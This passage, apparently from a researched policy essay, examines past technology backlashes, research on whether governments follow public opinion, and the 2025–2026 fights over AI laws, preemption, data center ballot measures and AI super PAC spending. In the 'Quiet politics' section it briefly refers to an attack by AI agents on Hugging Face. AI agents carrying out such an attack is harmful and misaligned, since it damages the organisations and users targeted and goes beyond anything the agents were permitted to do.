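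Courts moved faster once lawyers found a way around Section 230, the 1996 law that protects companies from responsibility for what their users post. In Los Angeles, lawyers for a young plaintiff argued that the harm came from the design of the apps, including endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and constant notifications. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that they compared the result to a digital casino. The jury awarded more than $6 million in March 2026, a day after a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. In August a New Mexico judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

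A larger trial, in a case brought by state attorneys general, began in Oakland on August 18. Meta settled eight days later, denying wrongdoing but agreeing to pay about $17 billion over 10 years to more than 40 states and several territories. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Some reports give a total of $18 billion, which includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

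Meta also has to change its products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also silence notifications during school hours and stop showing minors how many likes a post has. An independent auditor will have wide access to the company and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Auditors under the accord that AI companies signed at the White House report to the companies' own directors.

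The settlement also deals with displacement. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta complains that teens restricted on one app "simply move to another." If other platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its nighttime block gets longer. Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that about $5.3 billion of the settlement also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting such features and together paying a matching amount. Meta therefore doesn't have to accept the strictest limits while its rivals accept none, which was the problem facing the lone careful developer in the earlier example.

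The payments themselves may not hurt Meta much financially. Even $17 billion over 10 years is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion to New Mexico alone, over Cambridge Analytica and content moderation. The state had argued that only a sum large enough to affect the share price would change the company's behavior. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported that the shares were up 2% after the announcement, though investors expected an appeal and were also awaiting quarterly earnings.

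Public pressure may have helped bring about Meta's settlement with the states, since most state attorneys general are elected and jurors are members of the public. Still, a clever legal theory and damaging internal documents might have won without any backlash. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group that wanted tougher action, credits years of pressure from families and advocates as well as attorneys general. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, thought the trial evidence and a pending California bill had both pushed Meta to settle. The threat of a state law may have helped even though Congress had done so little.

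The changes came about a decade after the backlash began and five years after the Journal's reporting. A child who was 10 in 2016 had become an adult by the time the limits arrived. Nobody yet knows whether they will improve teenagers' mental health, and researchers still disagree about how much of its decline social media caused.

### What restraint has cost

Of these cases, Germany's nuclear phase-out has the best-studied costs. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, 2022) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if Germany had kept open the reactors it shut after Fukushima. It found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution,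 which an earlier version of the paper estimated at about 1,100 a year.

Defenders of the phase-out object that the same movement also built support for wind and solar power, whose output in Germany has since grown by more than nuclear output fell. If closing reactors was part of the political bargain behind that growth, the estimate compares the phase-out with an alternative voters would never have been offered. The objection has some force, but Germany could have burned less coal if it had kept the reactors running alongside the same wind turbines.

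The calculation is rougher for the United States. Coal's share of American electricity rose from about 46% in 1973 to about 57% in 1988, partly because utilities were also giving up oil. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013) that the world's reactors had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues replied that it was fairer to compare nuclear power with efficiency and renewable energy. That criticism is stronger for decisions today than for those of the 1970s, when wind and solar power were expensive and supplied very little electricity. But protesters were not responsible for every reactor that utilities canceled.

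The opposition to modified crops may have hurt people far from Europe. Scientists altered Golden Rice to provide vitamin A, which many poor children lack. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade because of delays to the rice. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover disputed that activists were to blame, arguing that breeders had struggled to produce a version that grew well enough for farmers. If they are right, much of that loss would have happened even without the opposition.

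The effects of rejecting a technology depended heavily on what replaced it. British supermarkets switched from genetically modified to ordinary soy at modest cost and without causing food shortages. German utilities could replace nuclear power with coal. Countries gave up almost nothing by banning reproductive cloning, though those that also banned cloning embryos for research gave up some medical work. The people harmed were often not the ones who had protested, since smoke from coal plants drifts across borders and European Union decisions can affect children in Bihar, India, who have no say in them.

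### Conditions that recur

| Case | Visible target | Who could refuse | Substitute | Allies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luddites, 1811–1816 | Frames and mills | Almost nobody, after Parliament repealed old trade rules | Hand work, at higher cost | A few sympathetic magistrates | Brief wage gains; machines spread |
| US nuclear power | Power plants | Regulators, courts, states and counties | Coal, gas and lower demand | Some governors and local officials | Some plants delayed or abandoned; most existing ones kept running |
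| German nuclear power | Power plants | Courts and parliament | Coal, imports and renewables | Green Party, later other parties | All reactors closed by 2023 |
| Modified crops in Europe | Food on shelves, crops in fields | Supermarkets and national governments | Unmodified soy and corn | Retailers and environment ministers | No approvals from 1998 to 2004; little grown since, but large imports |
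| Human cloning | The prospect of a cloned child | Legislatures and fertility regulators | Fertility treatment and adoption | Scientists and religious leaders | No confirmed births |
| Social media | Apps and famous executives | Nobody before release; courts afterward | Safer versions of the same apps | State attorneys general | Limits for teenagers on Meta's apps |

In most of the successful cases, opponents found an official or a company that had the power to reject the technology and something to gain by doing so. Mario Cuomo could win votes by opposing the Shoreham nuclear plant, and the supermarket chain Iceland could win customers by dropping genetically modified soy. The Luddites had plenty of local support but no such ally in Parliament.

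AI meets these conditions only in part. Data centers are as visible as reactors, and local officials can refuse to permit them, which helps explain why opponents have focused on them. The public cannot see a model being trained, and developers do not need a license from any American official to train one. A rule requiring approval before a developer trains or releases its most powerful models would give officials the power to refuse, much as the 1980 rule on emergency plans did for counties near reactors.

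A bigger problem is that AI is harder to replace. A shopper who rejected modified soy could buy a nearly identical loaf of bread, while an office that gives up AI may have to hire people or work more slowly. Customers could more easily switch from a careless developer's model to a careful one's, which resembles what supermarkets did, but they would need something like Europe's labels and tracing rules to tell the models apart. The large businesses that buy AI would be in the best position to demand these measures.

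Potential allies are easier to find. Governors in both parties have turned against data centers, and state attorneys general have now shown that they can force a technology company to change its design. Similar lawsuits could work against AI developers, because a developer chooses how its chatbot behaves and can't so easily blame users for what it writes. But a lawsuit usually requires that someone has already been hurt. Courts took years to deal with harm to teenagers, and they would be of little use against a single catastrophe.

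These six cases do not show how likely a backlash against AI is to succeed, because they are famous, and people tend to remember conflicts that were dramatic or changed something. Suppose 100 technologies met public opposition and 10 were seriously restrained. If historians wrote about eight of those 10 and only eight of the other 90, the opposition would have succeeded in half of the cases in their books, though the true rate was one in 10.

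A different choice of cases could also change how strong public pressure looks. Adding car safety, which Congress began regulating in 1966 after Ralph Nader's fight with General Motors, would make it look stronger. It would look weaker if the cases included in vitro fertilization, since many people were horrified by "test-tube babies" in the 1970s and later used the procedure themselves. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. It allowed them under local rules the next year, and the city became a center of the biotechnology industry.

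Comparing one technology across several countries is more informative because it holds more things constant. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared antinuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. France had large protests too, including one in 1977 at which a demonstrator died. But its national government controlled both the utility and the licensing process, so opponents had few ways to block a plant, and France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Four countries are too few to calculate a success rate, but they support the view that similar anger can have very different effects depending on who has the power to block a project.

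## When governments follow public opinion

For a fairer sample than famous conflicts, political scientists have collected hundreds of old poll questions and checked what the government did next.

### How often policy moves with opinion

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) identified 357 clear shifts in opinion in American polls from 1935 to 1979 and compared them with changes in policy. Policy moved the same way as opinion in 43% of cases and the opposite way in 22%. In nearly all the rest, policy didn't change.

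When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as public opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. Policy matched opinion more often when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. Page and Shapiro also found that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion. But they measured only the direction of change. If voters came to want strict safety tests for AI and Congress required weak ones, that would count as a match under their method.

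Paul Burstein (2003), in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, reviewed the studies published in major journals on whether public opinion affects policy. It did in about three-quarters of the tests, and it had more effect on issues people cared about. The effect stayed strong when researchers accounted for interest groups, parties and elites. Burstein warned against generalizing too far. Pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, so this research probably overstates how often governments follow the public on obscure issues.

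Salience may matter partly because politicians notice what voters are talking about. *Who Leads? Who Follows?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) cites research showing that Congress holds more hearings on the economy, health or the environment when more Americans call it the country's most important problem. Barberá and colleagues then compared Twitter posts by members of Congress and the public, and found that members followed the public's choice of topics more often than they led it, but responded most to their own supporters. Hardly anyone names AI when Gallup asks about the most important problem, so this research suggests that Congress will give AI less time than its unpopularity might seem to justify.

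### Whose opinion counts

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined whether average voters influence policy or may only appear to because richer people or lobbyists want the same things. Gilens and Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income scale and among people who earn more than nine in ten Americans. They also recorded which of 43 major interest groups and industries took a side, and whether the government adopted the proposal within four years.

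Each group's views predicted policy when the researchers looked at that group alone. When they included all the groups in one statistical model, the estimated influence of average citizens fell almost to zero. If the affluent and the interest groups stayed neutral, a proposal had roughly a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens supported it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five, and from 16% to 47% as interest groups went from strongly opposed to strongly in favor.

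On this evidence, public anger about AI would change the law only when well-off people or lobbyists shared it. Critics have raised serious doubts, though. One is that middle-income people and the affluent usually agree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reexamined the same proposals in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found majorities of both groups on the same side of 89.6% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance. However, the government adopted 37% of the new policies that only the affluent favored, compared with 26% of those that only the middle favored.

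When two groups agree this often, it is hard to tell which one the government is following. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) argued that the original test could greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income Americans. Gilens and Page replied that the simulated data behind this claim didn't match their own.

In earlier work, including *Affluence and Influence* (Gilens, 2012), Gilens had tried to get around the problem by keeping only proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this choice created a false result through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears when someone combines the parts. These invented figures show how it works:

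| Support among the poor | Chance of adoption when the rich are keener | Chance of adoption when the poor are keener | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 35% | No such proposals | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | No such proposals | 35% | 35% |

In both middle columns, a proposal's chances rise by 10 points when support among the poor rises by 20 points. But the average in the last column stays the same, assuming equal numbers of each kind of proposal, so a researcher who looked only at that column would conclude that the government ignored the poor. Enns found much the same pattern in the real data.

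Enns then tested the public as a whole alongside interest groups and found that policy responded about equally to the public and to business groups. This doesn't prove that average citizens have influence of their own, because their views match those of the affluent so closely that, as Enns accepts, the data can't separate the two.

In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), Gilens reasonably argues against taking reassurance from this agreement, because agreeing with a policy is different from influencing it. People who get what they want because someone powerful wants it too may get nothing when that person's views change.

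None of this research measures the influence of billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes is what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. When the statistician Andrew Gelman pressed him on this in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of...”* (2026), Enns agreed that the affluent and the very rich differ in political influence.

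For AI, the more useful comparison is between the public and organized business. Each of the rival studies shows that business groups have real influence, which they use mostly to block change. Among proposals on which at least one interest group took a side, Gilens and Page found that most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55% of cases and favored it in 36%. Change is also difficult for everyone in American government, which adopted proposals with 80% public support only about 43% of the time. People who want officials to refuse something therefore have an advantage over people who need a new law.

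### Quiet politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, offers an explanation of when business loses. Culpepper studied the rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Managers could lose their jobs because of these rules, but few voters followed the issue, and the managers usually got the rules they wanted.

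In Culpepper's account, business wins these quiet disputes largely because it has expertise that politicians lack. A politician gains few votes by mastering takeover law, so it is easier to trust the managers or leave the details to a committee they sit on. Journalists who cover the subject also depend on business for information. Once many voters pay attention, as they have to executives' pay, politicians can win votes by taking on business, so they have a reason to find other experts. Companies can still lobby, but legislators have more to lose by deferring to them.

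American local officials seem vulnerable to this kind of influence on AI. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and a similar number in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. But 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs. Officials who want rules but don't know what to put in them need advice, and many of the people who can give it work for developers.

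A scandal can draw public attention to a subject that usually gets little. In *Banklash* (2024), Culpepper, Jae-Hee Jung and Taeku Lee reported survey experiments in several rich democracies. Reading news coverage of bank scandals increased people's support for stricter financial regulation, a subject most people find dull and hard to follow. The experiments didn't test whether legislators would respond, but they suggest that voters don't need to understand a technical subject to support rules on it. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face could have a similar effect if people remember it.

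### The public as a thermostat

Getting a law passed can also weaken the demand that produced it. Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. In his model, the demand for more policy is the gap between the amount people want and the amount they have:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the level of policy people prefer, P is the level they think they have, and R is how much more they want. Suppose voters want AI rules of strength 8 out of 10 and have rules of strength 2, so R is 6. If Congress passes a law that raises the strength to 5, R falls to 3, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. If an accident then raises the preferred level to 10, R rises to 5.

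Wlezien tested the model on American attitudes to government spending from the 1970s onward. When spending on defense or a group of social programs rose, public support for further increases tended to fall, after he controlled for other influences. Soroka and Wlezien (2012), in *Policy Representation*, report that the public responds to policy change on many issues and in several countries. In Wlezien's model, people ask for less because they have received some of what they wanted, not because they have lost interest, as in the issue-attention cycle.

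The model requires people to know at least roughly what the government has done. This may be harder with AI than with spending, because newspapers can't sum up a testing rule in a single figure. If voters mistake a weak law for a strong one, their demand for more regulation will fall as much as if the law were strong.

Two surveys from 2023 suggest how the thermostat model might apply to AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed interviews with 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people considered the European Union's planned rules adequate. That fits the model, but a single survey can't show whether support falls after a law takes effect.

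*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that people in the United States who saw more risk in AI, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. A law that worked well might therefore satisfy some of the demand for regulation but also make people more willing to let the government do more.

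### Predictions for AI

#### Data centers

Data centers are the issue on which the public can most easily get its way, because the disputes are prominent and opponents only need officials to refuse a permit. Burstein's review and Culpepper's theory both imply that officials will side with voters in these disputes, even against wealthy companies. If developers kept winning permits in places where most residents strongly objected and were following the dispute, that would be evidence against both.

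Governors of both parties have already turned against new projects, so this prediction is no longer bold. Comparing rich and poor towns would be a more informative test. If Gilens and Page are right, opponents should win more often where affluent residents or other businesses join them. Equal success in poor towns without such allies would count against their view, though their evidence is about federal policy rather than local decisions.

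#### Safety testing

Most people want safety rules for AI but can't judge whether a particular test would catch a dangerous model. Research on overall public opinion suggests that governments will eventually pass a law that moves policy in the direction voters want. Culpepper's theory suggests that developers will then have the most influence over the details, such as which models the law covers, who chooses the auditors and whether a failed test prevents a release. Those details determine whether the law changes how companies train and release models.

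Public attention to AI may not last long enough to influence the detailed rules. A scandal could push legislators to require tests, but an agency might then spend two years deciding what counts as a test, with few voters watching. Developers could get much of what they wanted during that process, even after losing the public vote.

A strict testing law that developers opposed and hardly anyone noticed would be evidence against the theory of quiet politics. So would a fight that most voters followed closely and developers won on every important point. Observers would have to compare the final text with what companies had asked for, because some developers want legislation and could publicly welcome even a strict law.

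If Congress passed a strict AI testing law over the combined opposition of affluent voters and business groups, that would be evidence against the view that average citizens have almost no influence. One such law could be an exception, since Gilens and Page describe a tendency across many policies, but several would be hard to reconcile with that view.

#### After a first law

If the thermostat model is right, support for more regulation should fall after a first substantial law, even among people who still dislike AI. Developers may therefore have a reason to support a modest law before the public demands a tougher one. The expected fall in support also gives advocates of strict rules a reason to put the most important powers, such as inspectors' access to unreleased models, into the first bill.

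The model also predicts a reaction in the other direction. Suppose Congress used preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject, to cancel state AI rules and put little in their place. Voters who noticed the drop in regulation should then demand more.

Limits on data centers could also reduce public pressure for rules on AI models. Many people seem to have one general attitude to AI, so they may see a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to building, as a step toward controlling AI as a whole. Wlezien's model, by contrast, treats each subject separately, which implies that a moratorium shouldn't satisfy people who want safety tests.

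The thermostat model will be hard to test because AI keeps changing. If demand for regulation stayed high after a law passed, the model could be wrong, or new AI systems could have frightened people into wanting more. Comparing states would help, since people across the country see much of the same national news about AI. California and New York already have laws on advanced AI. Suppose people there who know about those laws were no more likely to want regulation beforehand than similar people in states without such laws, and are now just as likely to want more. That would count against the model.

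## Ballots, elections and bills in 2025 and 2026

Congress has tried several times to override state AI laws. The first serious attempt was a clause in a large tax and spending bill that the House passed by one vote in May 2025. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for 10 years. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

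The senators were less united than the count suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the push for preemption, had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted exceptions for children's safety and musicians' voices. Blackburn then backed out, the clause no longer had enough support, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. So some of the 99 still wanted preemption but didn't want to be on record supporting a clause that would fail.

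### State laws and attempts to override them

After the Senate left states free to regulate AI, California and New York did so. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, which only the largest companies can afford. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and bars them from punishing employees who report grave dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

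Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The version legislators passed that June would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, cut the top fine to $3 million and brought the text close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once the law takes effect in January 2027.

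Both laws apply to model development, and California's also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. But each developer writes its own safety plan, and no official has to approve a model before the company trains or releases it. Either law is hard to attribute to the backlash, since few voters followed them. Broad support for safety rules may have encouraged both governors to sign something. The New York bill was softened in private talks, which fits Pepper Culpepper's account of quiet politics.

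Supporters of preemption tried again in December 2025 but failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states could go on enforcing theirs unless a judge stopped them.

The next attempt to override state AI laws also included federal requirements for large developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Developers with revenue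 above $500 million would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and guard against a model evading oversight inside the company. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

Those fines could be heavier than California's, so preemption wouldn't necessarily weaken the rules. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called it a "generational mistake" because states could no longer go beyond the federal standard. His objection matters most for unforeseen dangers. If one appeared in the second year, states would have to wait for Congress, which usually acts more slowly than they do.

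The draft wasn't yet a formal bill, so it had no legal force. Days earlier, Trump had signed another order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models. Those reviews cover the models themselves, but developers can decline them.

### Data centers on the ballot before November

While Congress argued about preemption, voters began to decide questions about data centers directly. In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity rates, after campaigns focused on power bills. According to Fortune (2025), the issue resonated in that month's elections, but no exit polls had yet shown whether people voted with data centers in mind.

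In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, a Milwaukee suburb with a data center project that Trump supported, voted by about 2 to 1 to restrict future data centers. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, described the vote as the first of its kind in the country. The same week, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council member who was up for reelection, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data center, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*. Both places are in counties that reliably vote Republican.

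In June, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centers throughout the city. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reported that only another vote of the residents can lift the ban. New York State followed in July with a one-year moratorium on new data centers. A statewide halt is harder to avoid than a city's because a company has to build in another state, such as Pennsylvania, rather than in the next county. Neither measure regulates how developers train or test models.

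### The measures of November 3

Ballotpedia counted 41 local measures on data centers decided on November 3, 2026, and voters went against data centers in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Nine of those 40 votes were advisory, so local officials could legally ignore them.

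McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, added six earlier votes and counted 46 of 47 measures decided against data centers by November 13. Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, reported that Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two measures on December 1 that allow the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center project. That brings the year's count to 46 of 49 against data centers. Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on a moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban on large data centers on December 15.

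Counts of the November 3 measures differ because people disagree about which measures to include. The pollster Alex Lundry, who ran a results tracker, counted 47 on that day alone. His count included seven pauses in Maine, while Ballotpedia listed three moratoriums there. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) also found one exception, so the choice of list hardly changes the result.

Most of the votes weren't close. In Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions won a median of about 77%, and 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes that people cast. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. The margins varied with what voters were deciding:

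| What the measure concerned | Number of measures | Average vote for restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory question on whether people wanted data centers | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| A procedure, such as zoning or a required public vote | 5 | 51% |
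| A financial guarantee from developers | 1 | 87% |

The low figure for procedures matters to anyone who hopes the same voters will demand safety tests, because a testing law is also a procedure. Its benefits are harder to picture than those of keeping a data center off a field. But there were only five measures, and the average rises to 57% without Harwood, North Dakota, the only place where data centers won that day.

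Residents of Harwood, North Dakota, voted 325 to 105 against a rule that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. The result favored the industry, but the ballot measure didn't name data centers and wouldn't have affected the one Applied Digital was already planning there, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The mayor, who opposed the rule, said the vote wasn't simply a referendum on data centers. Clarksville is better evidence that a community can support a data center, because residents who gathered signatures to challenge the financing lost the vote. But construction had already started, and the vote concerned only the bonds.

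A data center measure usually reaches the ballot because a project has angered people or because opponents have organized. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, and Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments in ten of the state's cities and villages, all of which passed. A town that wanted a data center for its tax revenue would have little reason to hold a vote, so the 98% success rate in November doesn't mean that 98% of American towns would refuse one.

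Broader polls suggest that most would, though by smaller margins. In exit polls for NBC and CBS, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 65% opposed data centers in their own town and 52% opposed them in the state, but voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally. Many people would apparently accept a project somewhere else, which makes it easier to block a site than to pass a national limit.

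### Texas and Ohio

In the biggest upset involving data centers, Texas state representative Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott and became the first Democrat to win the governorship since 1990 (Scripps News, *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset*, 2026). She had urged Abbott to stop new data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions. She wanted the pause to last until the legislature met in January to pass protections for residents (Foxhall, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, 2026).

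Abbott had already halted approvals for data centers, so voters weren't choosing between a candidate who wanted to stop them and one who wanted to build them. Voters may have trusted Hinojosa more to keep the halt in place, but that is a smaller disagreement than headlines about a revolt against AI imply. Abbott's reversal also shows that public opinion had changed state policy before anyone voted.

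Abbott also had other problems. Calvin Jillson, a political scientist in Dallas, says in *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream* (Radcliffe, 2026) that Abbott had done nothing especially wrong but was visibly part of the Republican team. Abbott had begun the year with $105 million, compared with Hinojosa's $3 million or $4 million, and led in polls over the summer.

In Ohio's Senate race, data centers divided the candidates more clearly. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had lost his seat in 2024, ran ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and accusing him of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies. A Republican campaign committee's memo in August reportedly called data centers an anchor around Husted's neck. Husted sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need, but it didn't pass, and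 he lost by about five points.

Ohio is probably the best evidence for the claim that data centers changed a major race. Republican strategists were worried about the issue months before the election, when they had no reason to invent an excuse for losing. But Husted tried to recover by offering voters protection from higher electricity bills, which shows that they were upset about those bills and not about how companies test their models.

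In Georgia, Democrats won a third seat on the Public Service Commission, which gave them control of it for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). That result may matter more to data centers than many better-known races, because the commission regulates the power supply and rates of the state's main utility. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have also called for statewide pauses on data center construction.

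### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors tried to shape the elections through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, received money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) reported that industry-backed groups wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who favored regulation.

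The two networks spent more on a New York City congressional primary than on any other race. Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, lost it to Micah Lasher in June. The networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million in all primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. Bores said the spending had helped draw attention to AI. Other state legislators may also have learned from it that writing an AI law can attract a very well-funded opponent.

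Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election. By October 26, it had spent only $7.4 million on those races and still had $34 million available. The Intercept found that just 5% of direct spending by all AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Its article, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), attributed the groups' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

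Most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed lost, including the South Carolina senator who was their biggest bet of the general election, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Her opponent's ads had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million. They won every race that was never in doubt, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

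Their record doesn't prove that AI money hurt the candidates who took it. Republicans lost heavily nearly everywhere, so any group that mostly backed Republicans in close races would have a poor record. The other side also had plenty of money, with Democratic campaigns and their allies spending $140 million on ads against data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The more useful lesson for politicians is that the industry's money couldn't save its allies in a bad year but may still end a career in a primary, where few people vote.

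California voters gave the technology industry's leaders one clear win by defeating Proposition 40, a 5% tax on the wealth of people and trusts with more than $1 billion. The result suggests that the election was not a general revolt against rich technologists, since a revolt should have passed the tax easily in a heavily Democratic state. But the tax had other opponents, including Governor Newsom, and voters may have rejected it because they feared that taxpayers would leave. Fortune reported that San Francisco, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, voted for the tax, while Silicon Valley voted against it.

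### Did AI decide any races?

The day after the election, Carson called the results an "AI earthquake" (Curi, 2026, *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires*). A month later, Smith wrote that AI had rarely been the headline issue of the campaign (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Voter surveys mostly support Smith's more cautious description.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had been a major or crucial factor when they chose a candidate for Congress. Larger shares cited government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). In the same poll, 23% called AI and data centers a crucial factor, and about a quarter of voters in the Associated Press's poll said the same of AI data centers.

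People also tend to say that an issue mattered when a pollster suggests it. TrueDot.ai tested this in a survey of 1,952 registered voters, whom it split at random into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to those who said yes. Of everyone in the second half, 33% said data centers had influenced them.

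OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number. The difference between the two halves is still informative because respondents were split at random. When the same survey asked for the single most important issue, only 3% chose data centers, which ranked 14th out of 15.

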